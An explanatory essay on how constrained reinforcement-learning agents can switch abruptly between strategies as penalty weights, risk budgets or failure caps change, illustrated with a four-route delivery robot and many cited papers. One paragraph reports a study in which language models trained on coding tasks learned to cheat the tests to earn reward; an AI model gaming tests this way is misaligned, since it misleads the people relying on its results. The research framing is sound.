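# Abrupt behavioural switches in constrained agents as safety thresholds change

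## What is a constrained agent, and what counts as an abrupt switch?

A constrained agent is a system that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, subject to a limit on the harm it may do. Examples include a delivery robot that must work fast without hitting anyone, a self-driving car, a power grid controller, and a language model trained to be helpful without producing dangerous text. The safety threshold is the number someone sets for that limit, such as how many collisions are too many or how much lost performance a collision should count for. People adjust it when rules change, complaints come in, or the business wants more deliveries. A small adjustment often changes the agent's behaviour little, but sometimes the agent switches abruptly to a quite different way of working, with several times as many accidents.

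### The parts of the model

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. A state describes the situation the agent is in, such as a robot's position and battery charge, and an action is something the agent can do there. After each action, the environment moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies MDPs to language models that write out their reasoning.

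Even a small robot's policy can have thousands of entries, so it helps to describe its behaviour more broadly, as a strategy. A strategy is the recognisable kind of behaviour that a policy produces, such as taking the long safe route. Two policies that differ only in what the robot would do in a corridor it never enters produce the same strategy.

An agent that looks ahead has to weigh rewards now against rewards later. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay. The agent then maximises the expected discounted total

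J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where π is the policy, r₀ the reward at the first step, r₁ the next, and E an average over chance. With γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value; with γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90 per cent. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a smaller γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards.

Safety cost is a running total that designers keep separate from reward. In the simplest case, each step adds 1 if the robot bumps into somebody and 0 otherwise, and the policy's safety cost J_c(π) is the expected sum, with or without discounting. An exercise in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why the separation matters. One policy earns a reward of 90 and incurs a cost of 12, another earns 70 and incurs a cost of 5, and the limit on cost is 8. Maximising reward alone would select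 the first policy, but only the second is within the limit.

### Three ways to impose safety

The simplest method is a penalty weight. The designer picks a number λ and subtracts λ points of reward for every unit of safety cost, so that the agent maximises J(π) − λJ_c(π). In Kushwaha and colleagues' interpretation, λ = 20 means that one incident is as bad as losing 20 points of reward. The agent still faces an ordinary MDP with an altered reward, so any standard training method will work. But the penalty doesn't cap the total amount of harm, and the agent will cause a lot of it if doing so earns enough reward. Kushwaha and colleagues warn that a weighted penalty needs tuning and does not guarantee that the agent meets any particular limit.

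A risk budget works from the other end. The designer names the largest acceptable safety cost, d, and the agent maximises J(π) among policies with J_c(π) ≤ d. An MDP with one or more such budgets is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a framework whose theory goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Here the amount of harm is the input, and the price comes out of the calculation: the Lagrange multiplier, the reward that one more unit of budget would buy. Many training methods look for this price by feedback. They raise λ while the measured cost is above d and lower it while the cost is below, with the update

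λ ← λ + α(J_c(π) − d),

where α sets the size of the step and λ may not fall below zero. Bista cautions that an agent trained like this can exceed its budget while λ is still settling.

A budget cannot always be replaced by a penalty with the right weight, λ. The blog essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the argument that it can "seriously flawed". Even at exactly the right λ, several policies may tie, including some that break the budget, and the policy that solves the budgeted problem may have to randomise between actions.

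The third method caps the probability of failure. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines risk as the probability that the agent ever reaches a failure state and requires that risk to stay below a given bound. Researchers call such a rule a chance constraint. It differs from a risk budget, which limits an average, because agents with the same average can have very different probabilities of failure. Suppose two robots both average 0.1 incidents per shift. The first has one incident in every tenth shift. The second has ten incidents in one shift out of every 100 and none in the other 99. A risk budget of 0.1 allows both. If no more than 5 per cent of shifts may contain an incident, the first robot fails and the second passes. If no more than 0.5 per cent of shifts may contain over five incidents, the first passes and the second fails.

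Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability that a run's total cost exceeds a threshold, because a limit on expected cost may fail to control rare runs with very high costs. Their constraint depends on the full course of a run, so it loses the linear structure that makes risk budgets comparatively easy to handle.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives an inequality that connects the two kinds of limit: the probability of at least one visit to an unsafe state is never more than the expected number of visits. A budget of 0.05 expected incidents per shift therefore guarantees that at most 5 per cent of shifts contain any incident, though it may also forbid some policies that would meet the 5 per cent rule. If the run stops at the first failure, the count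 can only be 0 or 1, so the two quantities are equal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses an equality of this sort to turn a problem with a cap on the probability of entering an unsafe region into an ordinary CMDP.

### A delivery robot with four routes

A small invented example shows most of what can happen. A delivery robot commits to one of four routes at the start of each shift. It earns reward points for deliveries, and an incident is any contact with a person or an obstacle.

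| Route | Reward per shift | Expected incidents per shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 0.1 |
| C | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 9.3 | 0.25 |

Each route is a strategy. The robot decides once per shift, so we can ignore states and discounting for now and compare the routes using only the table's two columns, reward and incidents. In any pair of routes, the one with more reward also has more incidents, so no route is best until someone sets a threshold.

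With a penalty weight λ, route B scores 9 − 0.1λ and route C scores 10.5 − 0.4λ, and the robot takes the highest-scoring of the four routes. With a risk budget d, a robot that always drives route C needs d to be at least 0.4. A cap on the probability of failure requires more information than the table, which lists only averages. Still, the inequality that Wachi and colleagues give implies that at most one shift in ten on route B contains an incident, and at most four in ten on route C.

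### What makes a switch abrupt

A designer can gradually vary numbers such as λ or d. An abrupt switch happens at some value of such a number if the best strategy just below that value differs from the best strategy just above it, however close to the value one looks. When the number is a penalty weight, the two strategies are equally good at the value itself, which is called a breakpoint.

Such switches are easy to miss because the best attainable score usually does not jump with them. Xu states the standard MDP result that if no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε when γ = 0.9. The same bound applies to a change in the penalty weight λ. If no step has a cost above 1, changing λ by 0.01 changes the penalised reward of any step by at most 0.01 and, with γ = 0.9, the best attainable score by at most 0.1.

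No such bound holds for the action that achieves the score. Suppose one action is worth 5 and another is worth 5 + x. As x rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the best attainable value rises only from 5 to 5.01, but the best action switches from the first to the second. Xu traces the general case to a theorem by Claude Berge. Under mild conditions, the set of best actions can suddenly gain members at a tie, and a policy that has to pick from the set may then jump. An agent that kept its original action would receive slightly less reward, so the switch is not a malfunction.

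Under hard limits, an agent can switch between strategies that never tie in reward. If the robot must keep to a single route, and a looser budget allows a more rewarding route that the old budget excluded, the new route is better as soon as it is allowed. The best attainable reward therefore jumps when the robot switches routes.

### Three things people call a switch

Researchers use "switch", "jump", "transition" and "bifurcation" for sudden events that otherwise have little in common, so it helps to identify what was changing when the behaviour changed.

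The quantity that changes may be a design parameter, such as the penalty weight, the risk budget or the permitted probability of failure, or a lasting feature of the environment, such as the length of a corridor. The four routes illustrate this kind of switch, which is a difference between the best policies for two neighbouring settings. Unless the agent replans when the setting changes, these policies belong to two separately trained agents, and no single robot has to change its behaviour while operating.

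An abrupt switch can also occur when the agent's situation changes while every design parameter stays fixed. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) study a car that meets an obstacle in the middle of its path. A car starting slightly to the left should pass on the left, and a car starting slightly to the right should pass on the right. In their simulations, moving the start from one centimetre left of the centre line to one centimetre right was enough to change the manoeuvre. This jump happens within one policy and keeps the car safe, because a policy that varies smoothly with position would have to steer straight ahead from some start in between. Zou and colleagues prove that when the possible starting points encircle the obstacle and every run must end in the same goal region, no smooth policy can avoid a collision from every start. When they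 tested a smooth policy on a real mobile robot, the robot cleared the obstacle from starts at the sides but hit it from a central start.

The remaining possibility is a jump during training, when the rules stay the same and only the amount of learning grows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use "phase transition" for a qualitative change that follows a relatively small increase in training time or model size. One example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly succeeds. Another is the formation of induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the same text. In the models they describe, these formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (fragments of text) of training. Some jumps are artefacts of measurement, because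 a score that counts only exactly right answers can leap while the probability of the right answer climbs smoothly. Barez and colleagues hold that this explains only some of the reported jumps, since others also appear in continuous measures.

A jump during training can be mistaken for a switch between design settings. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) follows two language models as they learn to solve programming problems for a reward that depends on passing tests. For about the first ten training steps, the models tried to cheat the tests and failed. They then solved problems honestly until about step 25, when they went back to cheating and succeeded. The pattern held across five random seeds for each model. Anyone who stopped one run at step 20 and another at step 30 would see two different strategies. If the runs also differed by one per cent in some penalty, the penalty would look like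 the cause.

### Why one per cent can matter

When a robot has a short list of routes, a one per cent change in the penalty weight leaves it on the same route over most of the weight's range. If the change happens to move the robot from route B to route C, however, expected incidents rise from 100 to 400 per thousand shifts. The effect is therefore nearly always different from what people tend to expect, which is that loosening a limit by one per cent allows about one per cent more of whatever it restricts. It also means that a long record of harmless small adjustments is poor evidence about the next one. The penalised score is no help either, because it hardly changes at the switch, since the extra reward on route C almost exactly offsets the penalty for the extra incidents.

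The usual ways of choosing a weight also don't show where such points lie. For a comparison with fixed penalties, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries eight weights: 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. Among those that do not clearly reduce reward, it keeps the one with the fewest violations. In one driving task no weight met the reward condition, so it used 0.3, which came closest. This is reasonable for a research benchmark, but neighbouring weights differ by a factor of about three, and a switch anywhere between 10 and 30 would appear only as a difference between two test results. An operator who starts at 10 and later changes the weight by one per cent cannot tell from those results how far away the switch is.

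Sometimes λ changes without anyone adjusting it. The same work includes a method that updates λ from episode to episode, and on average λ rose to between a quarter and a half of its permitted maximum before gradually falling. An agent under such a rule can cross a breakpoint without a change to any setting that a person would think to log.

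## Why can a small change in a penalty weight flip the best strategy?

Neither the reward nor the safety cost of a fixed strategy depends on the penalty weight λ, so a plot of its penalised score against λ is a straight line. The line starts at the strategy's reward and falls by its safety cost for every unit of λ. The delivery robot's four routes have these scores:

- A: 6
- B: 9 − 0.1λ
- C: 10.5 − 0.4λ
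- D: 9.3 − 0.25λ

### The highest line

The robot takes the route whose line is highest at the current λ. The highest stretches of the lines join into a bent curve, the upper envelope, and each corner of the envelope is a breakpoint. Two lines cross where the penalty for the extra incidents exactly cancels the extra reward, which happens at

λ = (difference in reward) ÷ (difference in safety cost).

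Routes B and C score the same at a penalty weight of 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5, and routes A and B score the same at 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30. So C is best below 5, B is best from 5 to 30, and A is best above 30. A and C also score the same at 11.25, but this doesn't change the best route because B scores higher than both there.

Route D is never best, because it beats B only when λ is below 2 and beats C only when λ is above 8. It comes closest at λ = 5, where it is 0.45 points short. If a new shortcut raised D's reward from 9.3 to 9.8, D would be the best route for λ between about 4.67 and 5.33. Lowering λ through that range would then raise incidents from 0.1 to 0.25 and later to 0.4. Without the shortcut, no intermediate route is competitive, so incidents rise from 0.1 to 0.4 in one step.

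Lowering λ from 5.1 to 4.9 switches the best route from B to C. At 5.1, B scores 8.49 and C scores 8.46. At 4.9, B scores 8.51 and C scores 8.54. The best score rises by only 0.05, about half a per cent, but expected incidents quadruple. The switch appears in the envelope only as a change in slope. At any λ, the slope equals minus the safety cost of the best route, so it goes from −0.1 above the breakpoint to −0.4 below it.

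The direction of the switch is predictable. If one strategy is best at a low λ and another at a higher λ, the second must have gained on the first as λ rose. Its line must fall more slowly, which means it has a lower safety cost. The optimal agent therefore never becomes more dangerous when the weight rises or safer when it falls.

### How many breakpoints can there be?

Each line is highest over at most one unbroken range of λ, so a list of four routes can have at most three breakpoints. A robot that chooses again at every street corner, with 20 corners and three exits at each, has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Most of their lines stay well below the envelope, and the number that reach it depends on the structure of the problem.

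Mathematicians have studied that number for decades under the name parametric optimisation. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) covers 128 publications on it. The case closest to the robot is the parametric shortest path problem. Each street has a score b + aλ, where b could be the travel time and a the expected incidents, and the task is to find the path with the lowest total score for every λ. *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, 2018) shows a small network with six paths, four of which have the lowest total score for some value of λ.

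In larger networks the count can become very large. Daniel Gusfield proved that a network with n junctions has at most about n^(log n) such paths, and in 1983 Patricia Carstensen constructed networks whose count grows in the same way. For n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, the expression is about 10³⁰. Evdokia Nikolova conjectured in 2009 that planar networks, which can be drawn on a flat map without streets crossing, would have far fewer. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan refuted this by constructing planar networks with the same kind of growth. The count can be even higher for linear programs, in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) credits Katta Murty with showing that the number of times their best solution changes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

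Mathematicians constructed these worst cases deliberately, and some networks have far fewer breakpoints. In series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, the number of breakpoints grows only in proportion to n. When there are many breakpoints, the average drop in safety cost is also small. Safety cost never increases as λ rises, so the drops add up to the difference between the most and least dangerous optimal strategies. If that difference is 0.4 incidents and there are a million breakpoints, the average drop is 0.0000004. A problem with two breakpoints, like the robot's, is more worrying for an operator because one of them accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4.

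In an MDP, a breakpoint usually changes very little of the policy. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that, except in a set of problems with zero probability, neighbouring deterministic policies on the boundary of what is achievable differ in the action they take in just one state. Changing that one action can still change the agent's behaviour a great deal. If the state is the depot gate, a robot that turns left there instead of right will spend the whole shift in different streets, even though the rest of its policy is the same.

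The Eisner–Severance method, described by Nemesch and colleagues, finds the breakpoints without testing a grid of weights, provided the problem can be solved exactly for any given λ. It starts by solving the problem at both ends of a range. For the robot, C is best at λ = 0 and A is best at λ = 100. Their lines cross at 11.25, so the method solves the problem there and finds that B is better than both. It then repeats the procedure for each neighbouring pair. C and B cross at 5, and B and A cross at 30. No other strategy is better at either crossing, so both are breakpoints. The method finds them exactly by solving the problem five times. In general, for k strategies on the envelope, it must solve the problem between 2k − 1 and 3k − 2 times. Training a neural network does not provide the exact solutions that the method needs.

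### Why the score is continuous and the choice is not

Berge's maximum theorem applies to any score that varies continuously with both the option and the parameter, not just to straight lines, as long as the options form a fixed compact set, which any finite list does. The best score is then a continuous function of the parameter. The set of best options has a weaker property called upper hemicontinuity. If a sequence of parameter values approaches a limit, and a sequence of options, each best at the corresponding value, also approaches a limit, then the limiting option is best at the limiting parameter value.

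For the robot, C is the only best route when λ is below 5, B and C are both best at exactly 5, and B is the only best route just above 5. The theorem requires C to still be best at 5, because it is best for all λ just below 5. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that every route that is best at 5 stays best when λ changes slightly. Any rule that picks a single best route for each λ has to switch from C to B at 5, however it breaks the tie.

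Upper hemicontinuity gives the operator some protection because, as Xu points out, it prevents options that were far from optimal from suddenly entering the optimal set. A small enough change in λ can therefore only move the agent to a strategy that was already nearly tied for best. By listing the near-ties at the current weight, the operator can see which strategies a small adjustment could lead to. These strategies have similar penalised scores, but their safety costs can be far apart.

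Xu's *The Policy Cliff* extends the argument to MDPs, where the value of an action depends on everything the agent does later. The optimal action value, Q*(s, a), is what the agent earns by taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). To see why, let x be the largest change in any action value. The immediate reward contributes at most ε to x and the discounted future at most γx, so x ≤ ε + γx, which rearranges to the bound. Q* is therefore Lipschitz in the rewards, with constant 1/(1 − γ).

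Xu proves by construction that no such bound holds for the policy. The construction starts with a state in which two actions tie for best and the policy picks the first. Xu raises the value of the second action by a small amount ε, leaves the value of the first unchanged, and works backwards to find rewards that would produce exactly these values. The new rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ)ε, which is less than 2ε, but the second action is now the only best one, so the policy switches to it however small ε is.

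Splitting the probability evenly between tied actions doesn't prevent a jump when the tie breaks. Xu measures the jump by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. If m actions are tied and one of them becomes uniquely best, the distance between the old and new policies is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten.

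The theorem concerns changes to the reward in general, and a change in λ is one kind. Changing λ separates two tied strategies only if they have different safety costs. For example, two routes with the same reward and the same number of incidents stay tied at every λ.

Sometimes the breakpoint is at λ = 0. Xu considers a language model that earns reward only for correct answers, so short and rambling correct answers tie. Even a tiny penalty on length makes the shortest correct answer the only optimal one, and designers can add such a penalty deliberately to break ties. Xu also traces unwanted behaviour to ties. If following the user's formatting instructions earns no reward, a model that ignores them is just as optimal as one that follows them. These claims apply to perfectly optimal policies. Whether trained models behave the same way is an empirical question, which Xu explores in some experiments.

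### Are exact ties too rare to matter?

Exact ties can matter even though a λ picked at random between 0 and 100 has zero chance of being exactly 5 or exactly 30. Xu argues that near-ties are common in language, where many continuations of a sentence are about equally good. For safety thresholds, the more general reason is that people also change the weight after picking it, so it can pass through a tie.

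Suppose C is the only best route at λ = 4 and B is the only best route at λ = 6. The difference between their scores varies continuously with λ and changes sign, so it is zero somewhere in between. If there are more routes, the robot might switch to others before B, but it must still leave C at some λ, where C ties with the next route. A sweep from one optimum to a different one therefore crosses at least one tie. Taking smaller steps in λ doesn't avoid the jump, because one of those steps will still contain all of it.

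The objection holds for an agent whose weight is fixed, or changes only slightly from a value where no other strategy scores almost as well as the best one. The distance from the current λ to the breakpoint with a rival strategy is the gap between the best strategy's score and the rival's, divided by the difference in their safety costs. At λ = 20, route B scores 7 and route A scores 6. Their safety costs differ by 0.1, so the breakpoint is 10 units away. At λ = 5.1, B leads C by 0.03 and their safety costs differ by 0.3, so the breakpoint is only 0.1 away.

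For an MDP, the corresponding quantity is the action gap, the amount by which the best action in a state beats the second best. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a small disturbance to the action values can change the optimal action only in states with a small gap. *IncentRL* (2026) gives a usable condition. If an extra penalty has weight β and never exceeds C_max per step before weighting, the old policy stays optimal as long as

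βC_max/(1 − γ) < Δ,

where Δ is a gap that the best action has in every state. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, raising the weight by 0.001 takes at most 0.1 from any policy's total. If every action gap is above 0.1, nothing switches. The condition is cautious, since it allows for an agent that incurs the maximum cost at every step for ever. An agent that fails the test may still be far from a breakpoint.

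### Smoothing the switch with randomness

Designers can remove the jump with entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for being a little unpredictable. At each step, the agent receives a bonus αH, where H is the entropy of its choice and the temperature α sets the bonus's weight. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where the action values Q include future bonuses. Better actions are therefore more likely, but every action keeps some probability.

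Xu proves that this policy changes continuously with the reward. If no reward changes by more than ε, the total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state is at most

ε/(2α(1 − γ)).

As before, the action values change by at most ε/(1 − γ). Under the exponential formula, a change of x in these values changes the probabilities by at most x/(2α).

How useful the bound is in practice depends on α and γ. With α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier 1/(2α(1 − γ)) is 5, so a reward change of 0.01 shifts at most 5 per cent of the probability. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 5,000. A reward change of 0.0001 could shift up to half of the probability, and the bound allows a complete switch for changes of 0.0002 or more. The policy is mathematically continuous, but an operator who changes λ in steps of 0.01 could easily see what looks like a jump.

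The robot's choice between B and C shows the shape of the transition. To keep it simple, suppose these are the only routes and the robot chooses once per shift, with temperature τ. The probability of route C is

P(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.3(λ − 5)/τ)).

This falls from 90 to 10 per cent as λ rises from 5 − 7.3τ to 5 + 7.3τ, so the transition spans about 14.6τ. The 0.3 in the formula is the difference in safety cost between the two strategies. The larger this difference, the narrower the range of λ over which the robot switches.

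| Temperature τ | Width of the 10–90 per cent transition in λ | Incidents per shift at λ = 5.1 | Incidents per shift at λ = 4.9 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | ×4 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.39 | ×3.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.27 | ×1.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 0.245 | 0.255 | ×1.04 |

At τ = 0.01, the same small adjustment still more than triples the robot's incidents. At τ = 0.5, the adjustment is harmless, but only because the robot was already taking route C almost half the time at λ = 5.1, where the best route was B. It has about two and a half times as many incidents there as it would without the bonus. Xu acknowledges in general terms that the regularised policy gives up some reward and may give noticeable probability to flawed actions that score nearly as well as good ones.

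In tasks with many steps, the entropy bonus can also change which strategy is best, because an agent that collects it at every step gains by staying where many actions remain available. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studied agents with both this bonus and penalties for failure. In its experiments, the combination favoured policies that keep their distance from danger and cope better when noise disturbs their actions. But because such an agent gives every action some probability, it can't be completely safe where a single wrong action leads to failure.

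Developers of language models often add a penalty, related to the entropy bonus, for departing from the starting model. Xu describes this penalty as another tie-breaker. Among equally rewarded policies, it makes training favour the one closest to the starting model.

### How large must a penalty be to make the optimal agent safe?

If switches are hard to avoid, a designer may prefer to set λ above all of them, where the optimal agent causes no incidents. For the robot, the safe route A overtakes C at λ = 11.25, D at 13.2 and B at 30, so λ must be above 30. B, the least dangerous of the three rivals, therefore sets the threshold. A route with the same reward as B but only 0.001 incidents per shift would raise it to 3,000. If risks could be arbitrarily small while the reward for taking them stayed the same, no finite weight would be enough to rule them all out.

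*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which a finite penalty is always enough. It studies deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The viability kernel is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure for ever. Outside it, failure is certain but may be delayed, as when a robot has driven off a shelf but not yet hit the floor. The paper assumes that this delay never exceeds some number of steps, T. A penalty p at failure, discounted back to the moment the agent leaves the kernel, is then at least pγ^T. This supplies the missing lower limit on risk, and a large enough p outweighs anything the agent could earn before it fails.

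Their threshold for systems that move in steps is

p* = [G + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T.

Here G is an upper limit on the reward available during the fall, and V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel for an agent that acts safely. r_out is the highest reward for any step that leaves the kernel or takes place outside it, and r_in is the lowest reward for any step that stays inside. For every p above p*, the optimal agent avoids failure whenever it can and earns as much as any safe agent could, so in theory setting the penalty higher than necessary does no harm.

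Dividing by γ^T makes the threshold grow exponentially with the delay. Massiani and colleagues derive a formula for the threshold in the example of a robot on a shelf, which loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end and gains 1 point per unit of time while falling. Suppose the crossing takes 5 units of time and the robot discounts the future with a time constant of 1, so that a reward one unit away counts for about 37 per cent of its immediate value. The threshold is then about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit and about 295 if it lasts 5. A short-sighted robot also needs a larger penalty. With a time constant of 0.2 and a fall of 1 unit, the threshold is about 59. But raising the time constant from 1 to 10 also increases the threshold slightly, to 5.4, because the robot gives more weight to the points it loses while crossing the shelf.

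The threshold also depends on the reward for the task itself. In another example, a simulated satellite has to reach a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward is 1 point for being exactly in the target state, any penalty above zero makes the optimal controller safe. If the designers instead guide it with a reward for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty has to be at least 111. If they use a reward that subtracts points for high speed and thruster use, it has to be at least 136. Changing the task reward can therefore make an existing penalty too small to ensure safety.

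Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a simpler bound for a similar deterministic setting. After a violation, their agent is stuck in the unsafe state and pays C at every step for ever. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and an agent past the point of no return always fails within H steps, the optimal agent is safe when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

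The proof compares the best case for an unsafe agent, which receives r_max for H steps and then the penalty C at every later step, with the worst case for a safe agent, which receives r_min for ever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on C is 0.11 per step for H = 10, 1.7 for H = 100 and 151 for H = 500. Because the bound assumes both extremes, the true breakpoint can be much lower. In simulations with a fixed C, Thomas and colleagues found that a larger value reduced violations but slowed the learning of the task, so setting C higher than needed has a drawback in practice.

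Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, include environments with chance. They look for the smallest penalty that suffices whatever the rewards of the task are, and call it the Minmax penalty. As a reward for entering an unsafe state, it is the lower of R_min and

(R_min − R_max) × D/C,

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C now stands for controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of ending safely. It is 1 when actions always work as intended and 0 when they make no difference.

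Their smallest example has four states. From the start, one action leads straight to an unsafe state, and the other leads to the goal in two steps. Each step gives a reward of −1. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the optimal agent goes there, because a total of −1 is better than −2. If entering it gives less than −2, the agent goes to the goal. The formula also gives a penalty of −2, because the rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and C is 1. If each action at the start had the opposite effect 40 per cent of the time, C would fall to 0.2, and the formula would give a penalty five times as large for the same diameter.

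A weaker penalty can still keep the optimal agent safe in some tasks, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that it never does. If the goal is closer than the unsafe state, for example, the agent heads for the goal without any penalty, as the satellite does when its only reward is at the target. Their number is better read as a penalty that is always large enough, since a particular agent may switch at a smaller one.

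### When every policy carries some risk

On a real street, even the most careful robot has a small chance of an incident. Suppose the city closes route A, so that B, with 0.1 incidents per shift, is the safest route left. The robot then takes B for any λ above 5, so raising λ from 6 to 6,000 greatly lowers its score without preventing any incidents.

If we add a crawling route that earns 1 point and has 0.099 incidents per shift, it overtakes B at a weight of 8 ÷ 0.001 = 8,000. Above that weight, the robot gives up eight of its nine reward points to prevent one incident in a thousand shifts. Its choice is also extremely sensitive to estimates of risk. At a weight of 8,000, an error of 0.001 in a route's incident rate moves its score by 8 points, which is enough to reverse the choice.

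Making the penalty infinite does not solve the problem. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) considers tasks in which every policy has some chance of reaching a dead end, a state with no way out. If the penalty for reaching one is infinite, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can no longer distinguish a careful policy from a reckless one.

ROSARL avoids this problem by redefining a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of failure, even if that is not zero. This makes the question well posed again, but the resulting agent will accept almost any loss of reward for a slight reduction in risk, much like the robot on the crawling route. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents become very risk-averse and that the method treats all unsafe outcomes as equally bad.

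Thomas and colleagues sketch a different extension, in which the agent only has to avoid actions whose unavoidable risk is p or more. They assume that every such action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. For small p, their required penalty is

C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p).

With q = 0.5, H = 10, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty per step is 1.2 for p = 0.01, 10.5 for p = 0.4 and about 250 for p = 0.45. At p = qγ^H, about 0.452, the bound becomes infinite, and beyond that the argument no longer gives a penalty. But Thomas and colleagues also remark that q cannot be larger than p. If so, the denominator is never positive and the bound never applies. The bound can work only if there is a clear gap between acceptable and hopeless actions, with nothing in the environment carrying a risk just above p. A busy pavement has no such gap,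 because every increase in speed adds some risk.

Massiani and colleagues' theorem covers only deterministic systems, but they expect it to extend to uncertain ones if the agent can stay safe under every possible disturbance. If the agent can't, they expect penalties for failure to lead to worse policies, and they recommend an explicit limit on risk.

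## Does a risk budget switch the agent in the same way?

An agent under a risk budget does not have to switch abruptly, as long as it may randomise. Under a penalty weight, the delivery robot drives either route B or route C, and it switches between them at λ = 5. Under a risk budget d, it can drive B on some shifts and C on others, in proportions that change gradually with d. The Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which reward rises with the budget, jumps instead. Behaviour does change abruptly if the agent has to commit to one strategy. It can also change abruptly when the budget is the smallest that any policy can meet, or when the limit applies to rare bad runs instead of averages.

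### The occupation measure and the linear program

The occupation measure describes how an agent divides its time. For each state s and action a, it is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ].

This is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If γ = 0.9, a robot that drives for one step and then stands at its charger for ever has a share of 0.1 for driving and 0.9 for charging.

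A policy's expected total reward is the sum of each share times the reward for that state and action, all divided by 1 − γ. The same calculation with costs gives the safety cost. Both are linear in ρ, so a policy whose occupation measure lies halfway between those of two others has a reward and a safety cost halfway between theirs. Such a policy always exists, and it needs no memory. In state s, it takes action a with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total share of time spent in s.

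A designer can therefore solve a CMDP by choosing the shares directly. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, the problem is to

- maximise the sum of ρ(s, a)r(s, a),
- keep the sum of ρ(s, a)c(s, a) at or below (1 − γ)d,
- make the total share of each state s equal to (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ × the sum of P(s | s′, a′)ρ(s′, a′), and
- keep every ρ(s, a) at or above zero.

The third line is a conservation rule, under which the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived by a transition. Every line is linear in ρ, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

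### How much randomness does the agent need?

Without a budget, the possible occupation measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) explain in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that its corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP has an optimal deterministic policy. A risk budget cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along its edges. The policy at each new corner mixes the two deterministic policies at the ends of that edge.

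A theorem in Altman's book shows that with K budgets, some optimal policy needs at most K randomisations. A state where the agent uses two actions counts as one randomisation, a state where it uses three counts as two, and so on. The limit holds because a corner of a linear program has at most as many non-zero variables as equations, and there is one equation per state plus one per budget. Each state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero variable, which leaves at most K for extra actions. With a single budget, the agent can therefore follow a fixed rule everywhere except in one state, where it chooses randomly between two actions.

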